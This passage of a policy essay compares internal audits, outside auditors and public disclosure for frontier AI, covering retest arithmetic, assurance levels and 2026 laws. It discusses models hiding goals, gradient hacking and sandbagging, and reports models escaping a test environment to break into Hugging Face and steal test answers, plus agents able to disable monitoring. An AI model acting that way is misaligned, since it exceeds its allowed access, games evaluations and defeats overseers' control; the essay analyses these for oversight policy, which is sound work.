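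A review can also give false assurance by going out of date. Manheim and colleagues note that ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained image features in less than a year, so a review from 2022 would have been badly out of date by the end of 2023. AutoGPT, released in early 2023, links several copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit had tested for that use. An outside auditor might not have thought of it either, so the example supports repeating reviews more than it supports moving them outside the company.

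Companies also choose when the public gets the results. Manheim and colleagues complain that some companies published full model cards only well after release for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff widely adopt a model, rather than afterwards.

### Testing until the model passes

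Even a well-chosen test can lose most of its value if the company runs it repeatedly. Manheim and colleagues say that developers often use audits during development to "iterate on failure". The model fails, engineers adjust it, and the team tests it again.

Consider first what happens if nobody changes the model at all. In the invented example used earlier, 100 of 1,000 systems were unsafe, the check passed 95% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones, and a single pass left a 2.3% chance that a system was unsafe. Now suppose the company can try five times and needs only one pass. An unsafe system fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so:

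P(at least one pass in five tries | unsafe) = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

About 67 of the 100 unsafe systems pass, along with nearly all of the 900 safe ones. The chance that a passing system is unsafe is therefore 67 in 967, or about 7%. With ten tries it would be about 9%, barely below the 10% chance before any testing.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, so an unsafe system that has just failed still has a 20% chance of passing next time. This could be roughly true if each try used new questions or a different red team. If the company reran identical questions and the model gave identical answers, extra tries would let through almost no additional unsafe systems, and a pass would be about as strong evidence of safety as it is with a single try. If engineers trained the model on the questions it had failed, its chance of passing would rise with each attempt, and more than 67%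 of the unsafe systems would get through.

The company can create false assurance by reporting that a system passed a test without disclosing its earlier failures. Suppose the system failed four times and then passed. If the company disclosed all five results, a reader who knew the pass rates would put the probability that the system was unsafe above 99.9%, because a safe system would hardly ever fail four times in a row. A reader who heard only about the pass would put that probability at about 7%.

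Developers have a strong reply, which is that testing is meant to find faults so they can be fixed before release. Manheim and colleagues argue that a firm has already failed if it submits an unsafe system expecting the audit to lead to repairs. That seems too strict for ordinary development, because engineers discover many faults only by testing.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on how many unsafe systems the engineers make safe. In the example, 80 of the 100 unsafe systems fail the first test. Suppose engineers fix all 80, and every system that failed then passes a second test. Only the 20 unsafe systems that passed the first test remain, so the risk is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. This is slightly better than the 2.3% risk after a single test, and no safe system is rejected. But if the engineers fix only 40 and change the other 40 just enough to pass, 60 unsafe systems get through and the risk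 is 6%. If they fix none, the risk returns to 10%.

Retesting with questions the engineers have never seen recovers most of the loss. Suppose that they again fix only half of the 80 systems, and that the new test is as good as the first at catching unsafe systems. Only about 8 of the 40 unfixed systems then pass, and the share of passing systems that are unsafe falls to about 2.9%.

The reply therefore succeeds if the engineers remove the cause of the failure and someone confirms the repair with a test that the engineers did not use to guide it, but not if the same test was used to guide and confirm the repair. Outsiders can seldom tell which happened unless the company discloses how many attempts it made and what it changed between them.

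Keeping test questions out of the training data is not always enough. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers without the public knowing. Even if OpenAI never trained on them, it could have tested several versions of a model and kept the one that scored best. A company could select for a good safety score in the same way.

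### Repairs without a record

Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report serious failures even if the company has already fixed them. They argue that in financial auditing, correcting a misrepresentation doesn't remove the need to report it, because a firm that lied to its auditors once may have lied elsewhere.

Critics of internal review also doubt that the usual repairs remove the underlying problem. Developers often correct a model by fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. This may remove a particular bad answer but leave the model able to produce it. A user might recover that ability with a cleverly worded prompt or by fine-tuning the model again. Readers who see only the final score don't know about the original failure, so they have no reason to ask whether anyone has tried this. Secrecy also prevents other companies from learning which repairs worked.

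The comparison with accounting is weaker here than Manheim and colleagues suggest. A misrepresentation in the accounts is a false claim, but a fault in an unfinished model usually doesn't involve one. Publishing every fault would make the serious ones hard to find, and some descriptions would help attackers. Manheim and colleagues accept part of this, since they would let auditors withhold safety measures that publicity would compromise. A shorter record would meet most of their concern if it covered the serious failures, the changes that followed and how the repairs were checked.

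Under one proposed check on internal monitoring, a responsible developer should be able to show outside auditors a history of safety failures that its own staff caught. If it has none to show, auditors should treat that as a warning sign, because it is more likely that nobody looked properly than that nothing went wrong.

### A review that cannot end in failure

Manheim and colleagues say that an audit must allow for failure, but also that finding a dangerous capability does not mean the audit has failed. These statements are compatible, just as auditors who discover that a firm is insolvent have done their work properly, and others then decide what to do about the firm. The problem arises when a company conducts a review in which no finding would count against its product.

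Their example is the 2023 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. As they describe it, when a model was rated high or critical risk, OpenAI added safeguards until it could argue that the remaining risk was below its own threshold, rather than stopping the model. The reply about repairs applies here too, because effective safeguards do reduce the risk. But the same company built the safeguards, made the argument and decided whether it was good enough.

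The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found similar gaps in 2026. At xAI, they saw no procedure linking threshold breaches to release decisions, so the thresholds were in effect not binding. They recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, they could not tell which internal body, if any, could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. The reviewers worked largely from public documents and a survey that xAI did not answer, so they may have missed internal rules.

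OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after bad results, but outsiders still don't know which results would stop the next model's release. They would know if the company published a rule in advance and kept to it. Anthropic's 2026 policy lacks such a rule for many cases. Anthropic can publish a report of high risk and still release the model if it explains why the benefits justify the release. Such a report could be very informative, but its publication doesn't show that the model passed any test.

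Manheim and colleagues warn that if a regulator sets a fixed numerical limit on a risk and compliance is expensive, companies will be tempted to go as close to the limit as they can. This is one reason the researchers favour a standards board that would keep revising its guidance.

### When the model learns the test

The most speculative part of the argument concerns AI systems that pursue large goals on their own. Manheim and colleagues write that by repeatedly testing such a system against simple audits, internal teams could influence it to develop dangerous forms of deception.

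Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A model can do well on a simple test by behaving well everywhere or by behaving well only in the situations the test covers. If engineers use the score to guide training, they may end up with either kind of model, and they won't be able to tell which from the score.

Manheim and colleagues borrow from Christiano three more specific ways a misaligned system might escape detection. A model might tell its testers what they want to hear, which makes deception harder to notice. It might hide its real goals and behave well because it predicts that doing so will serve those goals in the long run. Or it might interfere with its own training so that the hidden goals survive, which is called gradient hacking. Manheim and colleagues say the first two have already appeared to some extent, but admit that nobody knows how far any of the three will go.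 Examples of deceptive models don't show that repeated internal audits caused the deception, and they offer no experiment that tests this.

The problem can also arise when a model has no hidden goals. The model may learn to refuse requests worded like those in the test and still comply when someone phrases them differently. Staff then see a string of good results and become complacent. The arithmetic of retesting covers this case too, and this behavior is enough to make a company's final score misleading.

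As remedies, Manheim and colleagues suggest auditing versions of the model that do not yet have safety measures, and keeping audits out of the development process. The second suggestion conflicts with Raji and colleagues' proposal that auditors work alongside developers to catch faults early, which they see as a main advantage of internal review. A company could get much of the benefit of both approaches by using one set of tests to guide repairs and reserving another for the release decision. A separate internal audit unit could keep the reserved tests from the engineers. Managers would still decide what those tests covered and what happened if the model failed them, and the arrangement would work only if the model did not recognise the reserved tests as tests.

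## The case for outside auditors and outside standards

An outside auditor can choose the tests, hide them from the engineers and decide what counts as a failure, all of which managers ultimately control in an internal audit. Brundage and colleagues argue for outside auditing because developers can't foresee every way their systems might harm people outside the company and have commercial reasons to find their own precautions sufficient. Safety teams may be pressured to test less, or to approve a release early to keep it on schedule. An auditor with no stake in the schedule can resist that pressure more easily, and one who has worked with several developers may notice a safeguard that one of them lacks.

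Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine confidential evidence and publish a conclusion that others could rely on, as accountants do. They don't think publishing more would solve the problem, because developers have good reasons to keep some facts secret, such as how a model might help someone build a biological weapon, and most readers couldn't interpret the technical details. A company may also use its most dangerous systems only internally, where customers can't test them. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, so they gain only if the auditor is independent of the company and has seen enough evidence.

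Most of these auditors would be private organisations working under government supervision. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do the audits themselves, and they don't want a single institution to hold so much power over AI. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

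An audit can be accurate about the model it covers and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A developer usually has many models, including research versions, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who finds the public chatbot well controlled may know nothing about a riskier tool that the company's staff use every day.

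Suppose, in an invented example, that a company has 50 models in use and that three of them have inadequate safeguards. An auditor who picks ten at random will miss all three about half the time:

P(all three missed) = (40 × 39 × 38) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.50

If the company picks the ten, it can make sure the auditor misses all three, and everything it says about the ten can still be true.

Other errors come from the software around a model. Filters, standing instructions, search tools and limits on use all affect how the model behaves, and the company can change any of them after the audit without changing the model. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat might still help with the same task in pieces when a program links many of its actions. And if a company guards its public service well but protects the model's weights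 badly, a thief could copy the weights and run the model without the filters the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its decision-making together. Hardware records are useful because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. If a company can't account for some of its computing power, it may have trained a model it didn't mention, or may not know what its staff are doing. Interviews can help an auditor learn who wrote a safety document and what that person stood to gain or lose, and so judge how far to trust it.

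This is a much wider job than most outside testers do now, but anyone who examined only the model would miss some of the failings critics describe. Testing Google DeepMind's models, for example, could not have shown the Future of Life Institute's reviewers who had the power to stop a release.

### Findings that expire

A correct finding about a frontier model can become misleading within days because companies keep changing their products. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade until auditors completed a new review.

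Like Gomez and colleagues, they want auditors to check the fast-changing parts of a company more often than the stable ones. A new release, a large training run or a serious incident would prompt a separate review.

For example, an auditor might find that a model gives little help with cyberattacks, and the company might then give the model a tool for running code. The report would still describe the old product accurately, but if it expired automatically when the product changed, customers would know not to rely on it for the new one.

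It is hard to decide which changes to a product are large enough to void its certificate. Accountants have thresholds for how big an error must be before it matters, but AI auditors have not agreed on an equivalent. If the threshold is too low, certificates will lapse so often that customers may stop paying attention to them, but if it is too high, a certificate could stay valid after a change that made the product dangerous.

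### What questions alone can't reveal

Most outside testers have black-box access, which means they can send questions to a model and read its answers but can't see how it works. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that this is not enough. Testers learn only about the questions they thought to ask, and when they find a fault, they often can't explain it or tell which part of the system caused it.

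An audit can find no harmful answers even if the model will give many of them in public use. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer once in every 100,000 requests, at random, and an auditor sends 10,000. The chance that the auditor sees no harmful answer is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. If the public sends the model 100 million requests a day, it will give about 1,000 harmful answers daily. These numbers are invented, and real faults tend to cluster around particular kinds of request. Clustering makes the faults easier to find for a skilled tester who guesses the right kind, and harder to find for other testers.

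Auditors with white-box access can inspect a model's weights and internal calculations. They can calculate how small changes to a question would alter the answer, and use this to search systematically for harmful answers. They can also fine-tune the model, which may restore an ability that safety training suppressed but didn't remove. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, code, data and the company's own test results. Auditors can use these to learn how the developers built the model and where problems are most likely.

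Black-box tests are still useful, because a harmful answer is a real fault however little else the tester could see. Limited access matters most when the tester finds nothing and the company cites that result as evidence of safety.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues think some audits don't need complete access. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The level reflects the strength of the evidence, not the company's safety, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

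| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Questions to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | The system has no glaring faults | Feasible; a few pilots exist |
| AAL-2: moderate | Some access to internal workings; samples of training logs; safety documents; staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not lying | The company's tests and procedures worked as described in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
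| AAL-3: high | All models and relevant records, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Major hidden training runs and serious safety gaps are very unlikely | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4: very high | The same, plus hardware inspection, tamper-evident records and unannounced visits | Very little | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it was determined to cheat | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

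An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks, sometimes a few months. The auditors run their own tests, do limited red-teaming and interview key staff about who reports to whom. They can catch dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but would probably miss those that take skill to draw out. They also have little chance of detecting a lie. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call this an audit. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. For that review, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it.

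They nevertheless recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general. That is a defensible starting point, but a company that advertised its model as "audited" without stating the level could lead readers to assume a much deeper investigation.

At AAL-2, auditors still use the company's documents as a guide but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves over several months. They repeat some of the company's tests, look for signs that a model has deliberately underperformed, and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. They might catch a company that had published only its most flattering results, but they could still miss a problem in an area they hadn't sampled, or a carefully hidden training run. Brundage and colleagues set a target of early to mid-2026 for the leading companies to reach this level, provided that auditors and companies could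 agree on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets.

An AAL-3 audit resembles permanent supervision. The lead auditor stays for years, can examine any system or decision, and reviews large training runs and releases as they happen. This should expose most attempts at concealment. But anyone who expects the company to exploit every chance to cheat still could not rely on the result in a very dangerous situation, because the company might have tampered with the monitoring.

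AAL-4 is meant to convince that sceptic. Several audit teams that share no dependencies work separately, inspectors arrive without warning, and specialists destroy samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might need such evidence to verify an agreement on AI safety. Auditors at this level must show that the evidence they have seen is complete, which is extremely difficult when an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

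The two upper levels still largely need research. Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote, and the dates they gave assumed that significant investment would begin soon. They also want watchdogs to measure whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Without that measurement, readers can't tell whether an AAL-2 report from one auditor deserves as much confidence as one from another.

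### Who writes the standard

Even an independent auditor with full access needs standards to judge the company against. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI are detailed enough for this. Existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy but specify little about what it must contain. If the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own policy, a company with a weak policy can do well, as Google's privacy assessment suggests.

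Manheim and colleagues argue that writing more standards can do harm, because companies and auditors then face a growing number of inconsistent rules that soon go out of date. A model can also become more dangerous without changing. One that gives no useful help with a biological weapon today might give useful help after somebody releases better software for designing biological molecules, and an auditor working from last year's checklist would pass it again.

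One proposal is a standing AI Audit Standards Board that would keep developing and revising audit methods. Under this proposal, auditors would examine how a company collects data, trains its models and monitors them after release, partly because attackers can corrupt training data in ways that nobody can detect in the finished model. Auditors would also assess whether employees take safety seriously, as inspectors do in aviation and nuclear power. People harmed by AI systems would help decide what auditors look for, alongside developers, auditors and governments.

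Manheim and colleagues point out that audit standards don't have to be regulations. That makes a standards board easier to set up, but a company could ignore even an excellent standard. Someone would still need the legal power to disqualify bad auditors and make companies act on a failed audit.

In American accounting, the Financial Accounting Standards Board sets the rules, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar oversight board for AI, which they call an "auditor of auditors". It would be a non-profit that sets standards for audit firms, examines the quality of their work, and fines them or withdraws their credentials for serious violations. It could check an audit by having a second firm repeat it with the same access. The body could pay higher salaries than the government, which would have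 the final say on the standards.

The penalties would fall on auditors. A developer that failed an audit would answer to whoever had required the audit, such as a regulator, an insurer or a government department choosing a supplier. If nobody had required it, the developer could accept the bad publicity and carry on.

Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) gives private organisations a larger role. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a limit on some risk, and licenses private regulators to work out how companies should achieve it. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators. The government can take away the licence of a regulator whose clients don't meet the target. Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a related scheme in the United States, in which the licensed bodies are called independent verification organisations.

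Competition between verifiers could produce better tests than a government would devise. It could also reward the most lenient verifier, since the company chooses which one to pay. The government therefore has to measure the results itself. This is feasible when failures are frequent, as with faulty consumer goods, but far harder for a catastrophe that might never happen, because ten years without one could be due to excellent verification or to luck.

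### What the law requires so far

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, SB 315, covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 2028, each must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The developer must also publish a redacted version of the audit report (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). If a developer breaks the law, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

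The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. That is a considerable advance on self-reporting, but confirming that a process works as intended does not show that the company's goals for it were adequate. The penalties are also modest. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $3 million penalty is about 0.6% of a year's revenue. The maximum for a first violation is roughly what Brundage and colleagues think the cheapest AAL-2 audit would cost, so the attorney general's fines alone may not give a rich company enough reason to welcome a thorough audit.

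California's governor signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires frontier developers to be audited. SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations. Applicants propose their own tests and methods, and the agency judges whether the applicants are competent and independent. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing these organisations, taking account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentations and cybersecurity lapses. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

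A developer that volunteers for an audit may gain some advantage in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider that an audit took place under one of the recognised standards, but this does not decide the case. Brundage and colleagues warn that almost everyone would be worse off if companies got broad protection from liability in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified people.

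California's other law, AB 1405, governs the auditors' conduct. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out the audits it covers without joining a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general. Auditors register by supplying information about themselves and paying a fee, so the register may be better at exposing misconduct than at identifying skilled auditors.

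In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would combine compulsory audits with licensed verifiers. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a June draft of related legislation would have had the head of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license and oversee the verifiers.

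The FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to write a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and an independent auditor would check each year whether they complied, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). King writes in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that, for very large developers, a licensed verifier would also assess whether the framework, if properly followed, was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill, but the distinction between compliance and adequacy is important whether or not one agrees with him. If a company promised to test each new model for an hour and always did so, a compliance auditor would have to report that it had complied, but a verifier could report that an hour was too short.

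The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates on behalf of Congress, report every year on whether the audit industry remains independent of the companies it audits, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. OpenAI supports the provision for outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

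Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can itself evaluate a general-purpose model if it lacks the information to judge whether the provider has complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand technical access, including to source code. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date these enforcement powers begin. For a large company, the possible fine is many times the Illinois maximum, but the Commission decides when to evaluate and may never evaluate a particular model.

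On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and has no legal consequences, so a company that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would risk only embarrassment.

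These measures could produce the tangle of standards that Manheim and colleagues fear. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as a patchwork, and Virginia has told its officials to study its own verifier scheme, according to DLA Piper (2026). California's legislators anticipated this problem in SB 813, under which the agency should align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and accept reports that a company prepared for similar rules elsewhere. In the announcement *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the bill's sponsors promise developers "a single, clear national standard". A single standard would be simpler, but if it were too weak, companies across the country could pass inadequate audits.

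### Cost and delay

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost between $300,000 and $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. A million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois covers, so it is hard to call that expense prohibitive for such companies. The same expense could seriously burden a small developer that trained a very capable model.

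The cost of an outside audit is easier to justify because many customers can share the benefit. A hospital and a bank that want to use the same model can both rely on one audit, instead of each investigating the model or taking the developer's word. But if only careful companies pay for audits, they spend time and money that less careful rivals save. Brundage and colleagues therefore want wide participation, and suggest that governments begin by requiring audits of the AI they buy for areas such as health and defence.

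Public bodies also have to pay to supervise auditors. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Fees from registered auditors would cover at least part of this cost, but they might make it harder for small audit firms to enter the business.

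Delay may be a stronger objection than cost. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so auditors could finish their report on one model just as its successor went on sale. Permanent access would help, because auditors who already knew the company's systems could focus on what had changed, but it would push Brundage and colleagues' proposal towards its more expensive levels.

### Secrecy

Companies can reasonably object that an auditor with deep access might leak trade secrets or make the model weights easier to steal. Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries already let outsiders examine sensitive material under strict conditions. Before a merger, for example, companies often let a separate "clean team" study confidential information and keep its members out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI auditors could work on the company's premises, use devices the company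 monitors, or divide the work so that only a few people see the most sensitive parts.

Technical methods may eventually let an auditor and a company keep their secrets from each other. Auditors need this protection too, because if the company can watch the tests, its engineers can prepare the next model for them. The organisation OpenMined tested one such method with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using specially secured computer chips, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

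Companies can also use security rules as an excuse to refuse auditors access. DLA Piper notes that in Illinois, the auditor must have all necessary materials but must also follow the developer's security and confidentiality requirements. These two obligations could easily conflict. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle such disputes quickly. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

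A company could also use redactions in the published report to hide embarrassing findings along with ones that are dangerous to publish. Under California's SB 813, a verifier that redacts its annual report to the state must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security allows, and must keep the original for five years. A similar rule for audits of developers would at least let readers see where the gaps were.

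### Too few auditors

A good audit team needs to understand AI testing, computer security and corporate governance, and some audits also require a biologist or a weapons specialist. Few organisations have all of this expertise. Many of the best-qualified AI experts work for the developers or own shares in them, which makes it harder to find enough independent ones.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in specialists. A large accounting firm might provide the auditing expertise and hire a small AI laboratory to do the testing. Universities are another source of specialists, since graduate students and professors have many of the technical skills and might welcome the income. An accreditation programme could teach them the rest, and people without accreditation could still do limited technical work.

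This will take time, and a law that required more audits than competent auditors could perform would encourage poor audits. Illinois has allowed until 2028. Whether that is long enough depends partly on the standard of audit the state accepts, because more firms can run a few weeks of tests than can fully examine a company.

Potential auditors also face legal risk. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report might sue the audit firm, which is usually much smaller. Some firms could reasonably decline to audit the most dangerous systems, for which the public most needs an outside view. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. They warn that careless drafting could leave neither the auditor nor the developer liable for harm that the audit should have covered.

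## The case for public disclosure, and what disclosure alone achieves

If qualified auditors are scarce and fear lawsuits, lawmakers could instead make companies publish what they know about their models and let anyone check it. Publication has already allowed critics to make some of the sharpest criticisms of AI companies without a contract or the company's permission. Four developers had published their evaluations, so Shieh and Monroe-White could count the bias tests that had little to do with ordinary use. Both versions of Anthropic's policy were public, so readers could see that the company had dropped its pledge to pause.

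Publication also takes little extra work. A developer that already tests its models only has to write up the results, and nobody has to train a new profession of auditors or wait months for their reports. A law that requires companies to describe their testing also lets them switch to better tests as researchers find them, and lets readers judge the change, whereas a law that prescribes a particular test may still require it after it is outdated. And if a company tells the public that it monitors every experiment, a court can compare that statement with the company's records.

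Brundage and colleagues object that publication can't be sufficient, because some important facts are too dangerous to publish. Even if it isn't sufficient, supporters can argue that governments should start with it while they learn what else they need.

### What California requires

California took this approach in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), the governor signed it in September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed an earlier bill by SB 53's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, after objections from the technology industry. That bill originally provided for third-party audits, which SB 53 does not require.

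The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have the heaviest duties. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it sets its thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and a justification.

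When one of these developers releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

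The act does not specify where a company should set its thresholds or how it should test for them. A company has to explain its approach to outside assessment, but it could apparently comply by stating that it doesn't use any.

Some of the most useful information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their own models internally every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Californians can't obtain these reports under the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual, anonymized report on the incidents.

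A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, or doesn't follow its own framework. The last matters most because it turns a voluntary policy into a legal duty. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith.

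*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the general design of SB 53. Governments that act early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own precautions, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to verify it. The report concedes that California must strengthen its evaluation system and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives reports under the law, though this gives them no obvious common interest.

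### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The act's first public test came within about five weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. OpenAI said in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

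OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, compared the framework with the system card and concluded that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

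OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the wording in the system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

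The public documents helped outsiders find the disagreement but not resolve it. In court, the good-faith exemption might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance. But the act makes breaking the framework a separate violation, which the exemption doesn't cover, so the court would still have to decide what the framework required. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

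The same sentence of the framework caused trouble again in July. Two OpenAI models, one unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. They reportedly worked on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that autonomy was no longer in doubt.

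Critics also asked whether the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought a plain reading of the definition suggested that they had. But he admitted this was debatable, because the definition refers to unknown software flaws "of all severity levels" and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the flaws in this attack qualified. OpenAI didn't answer the question at the time, but it promised a technical report after its review.

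### From public statements to a lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, then missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also accuses the company of failing to follow its internal policies.

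This is how publication is supposed to expose false statements. OpenAI had publicly described its precautions, so California could compare that description with what happened. Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's later publications. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

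OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

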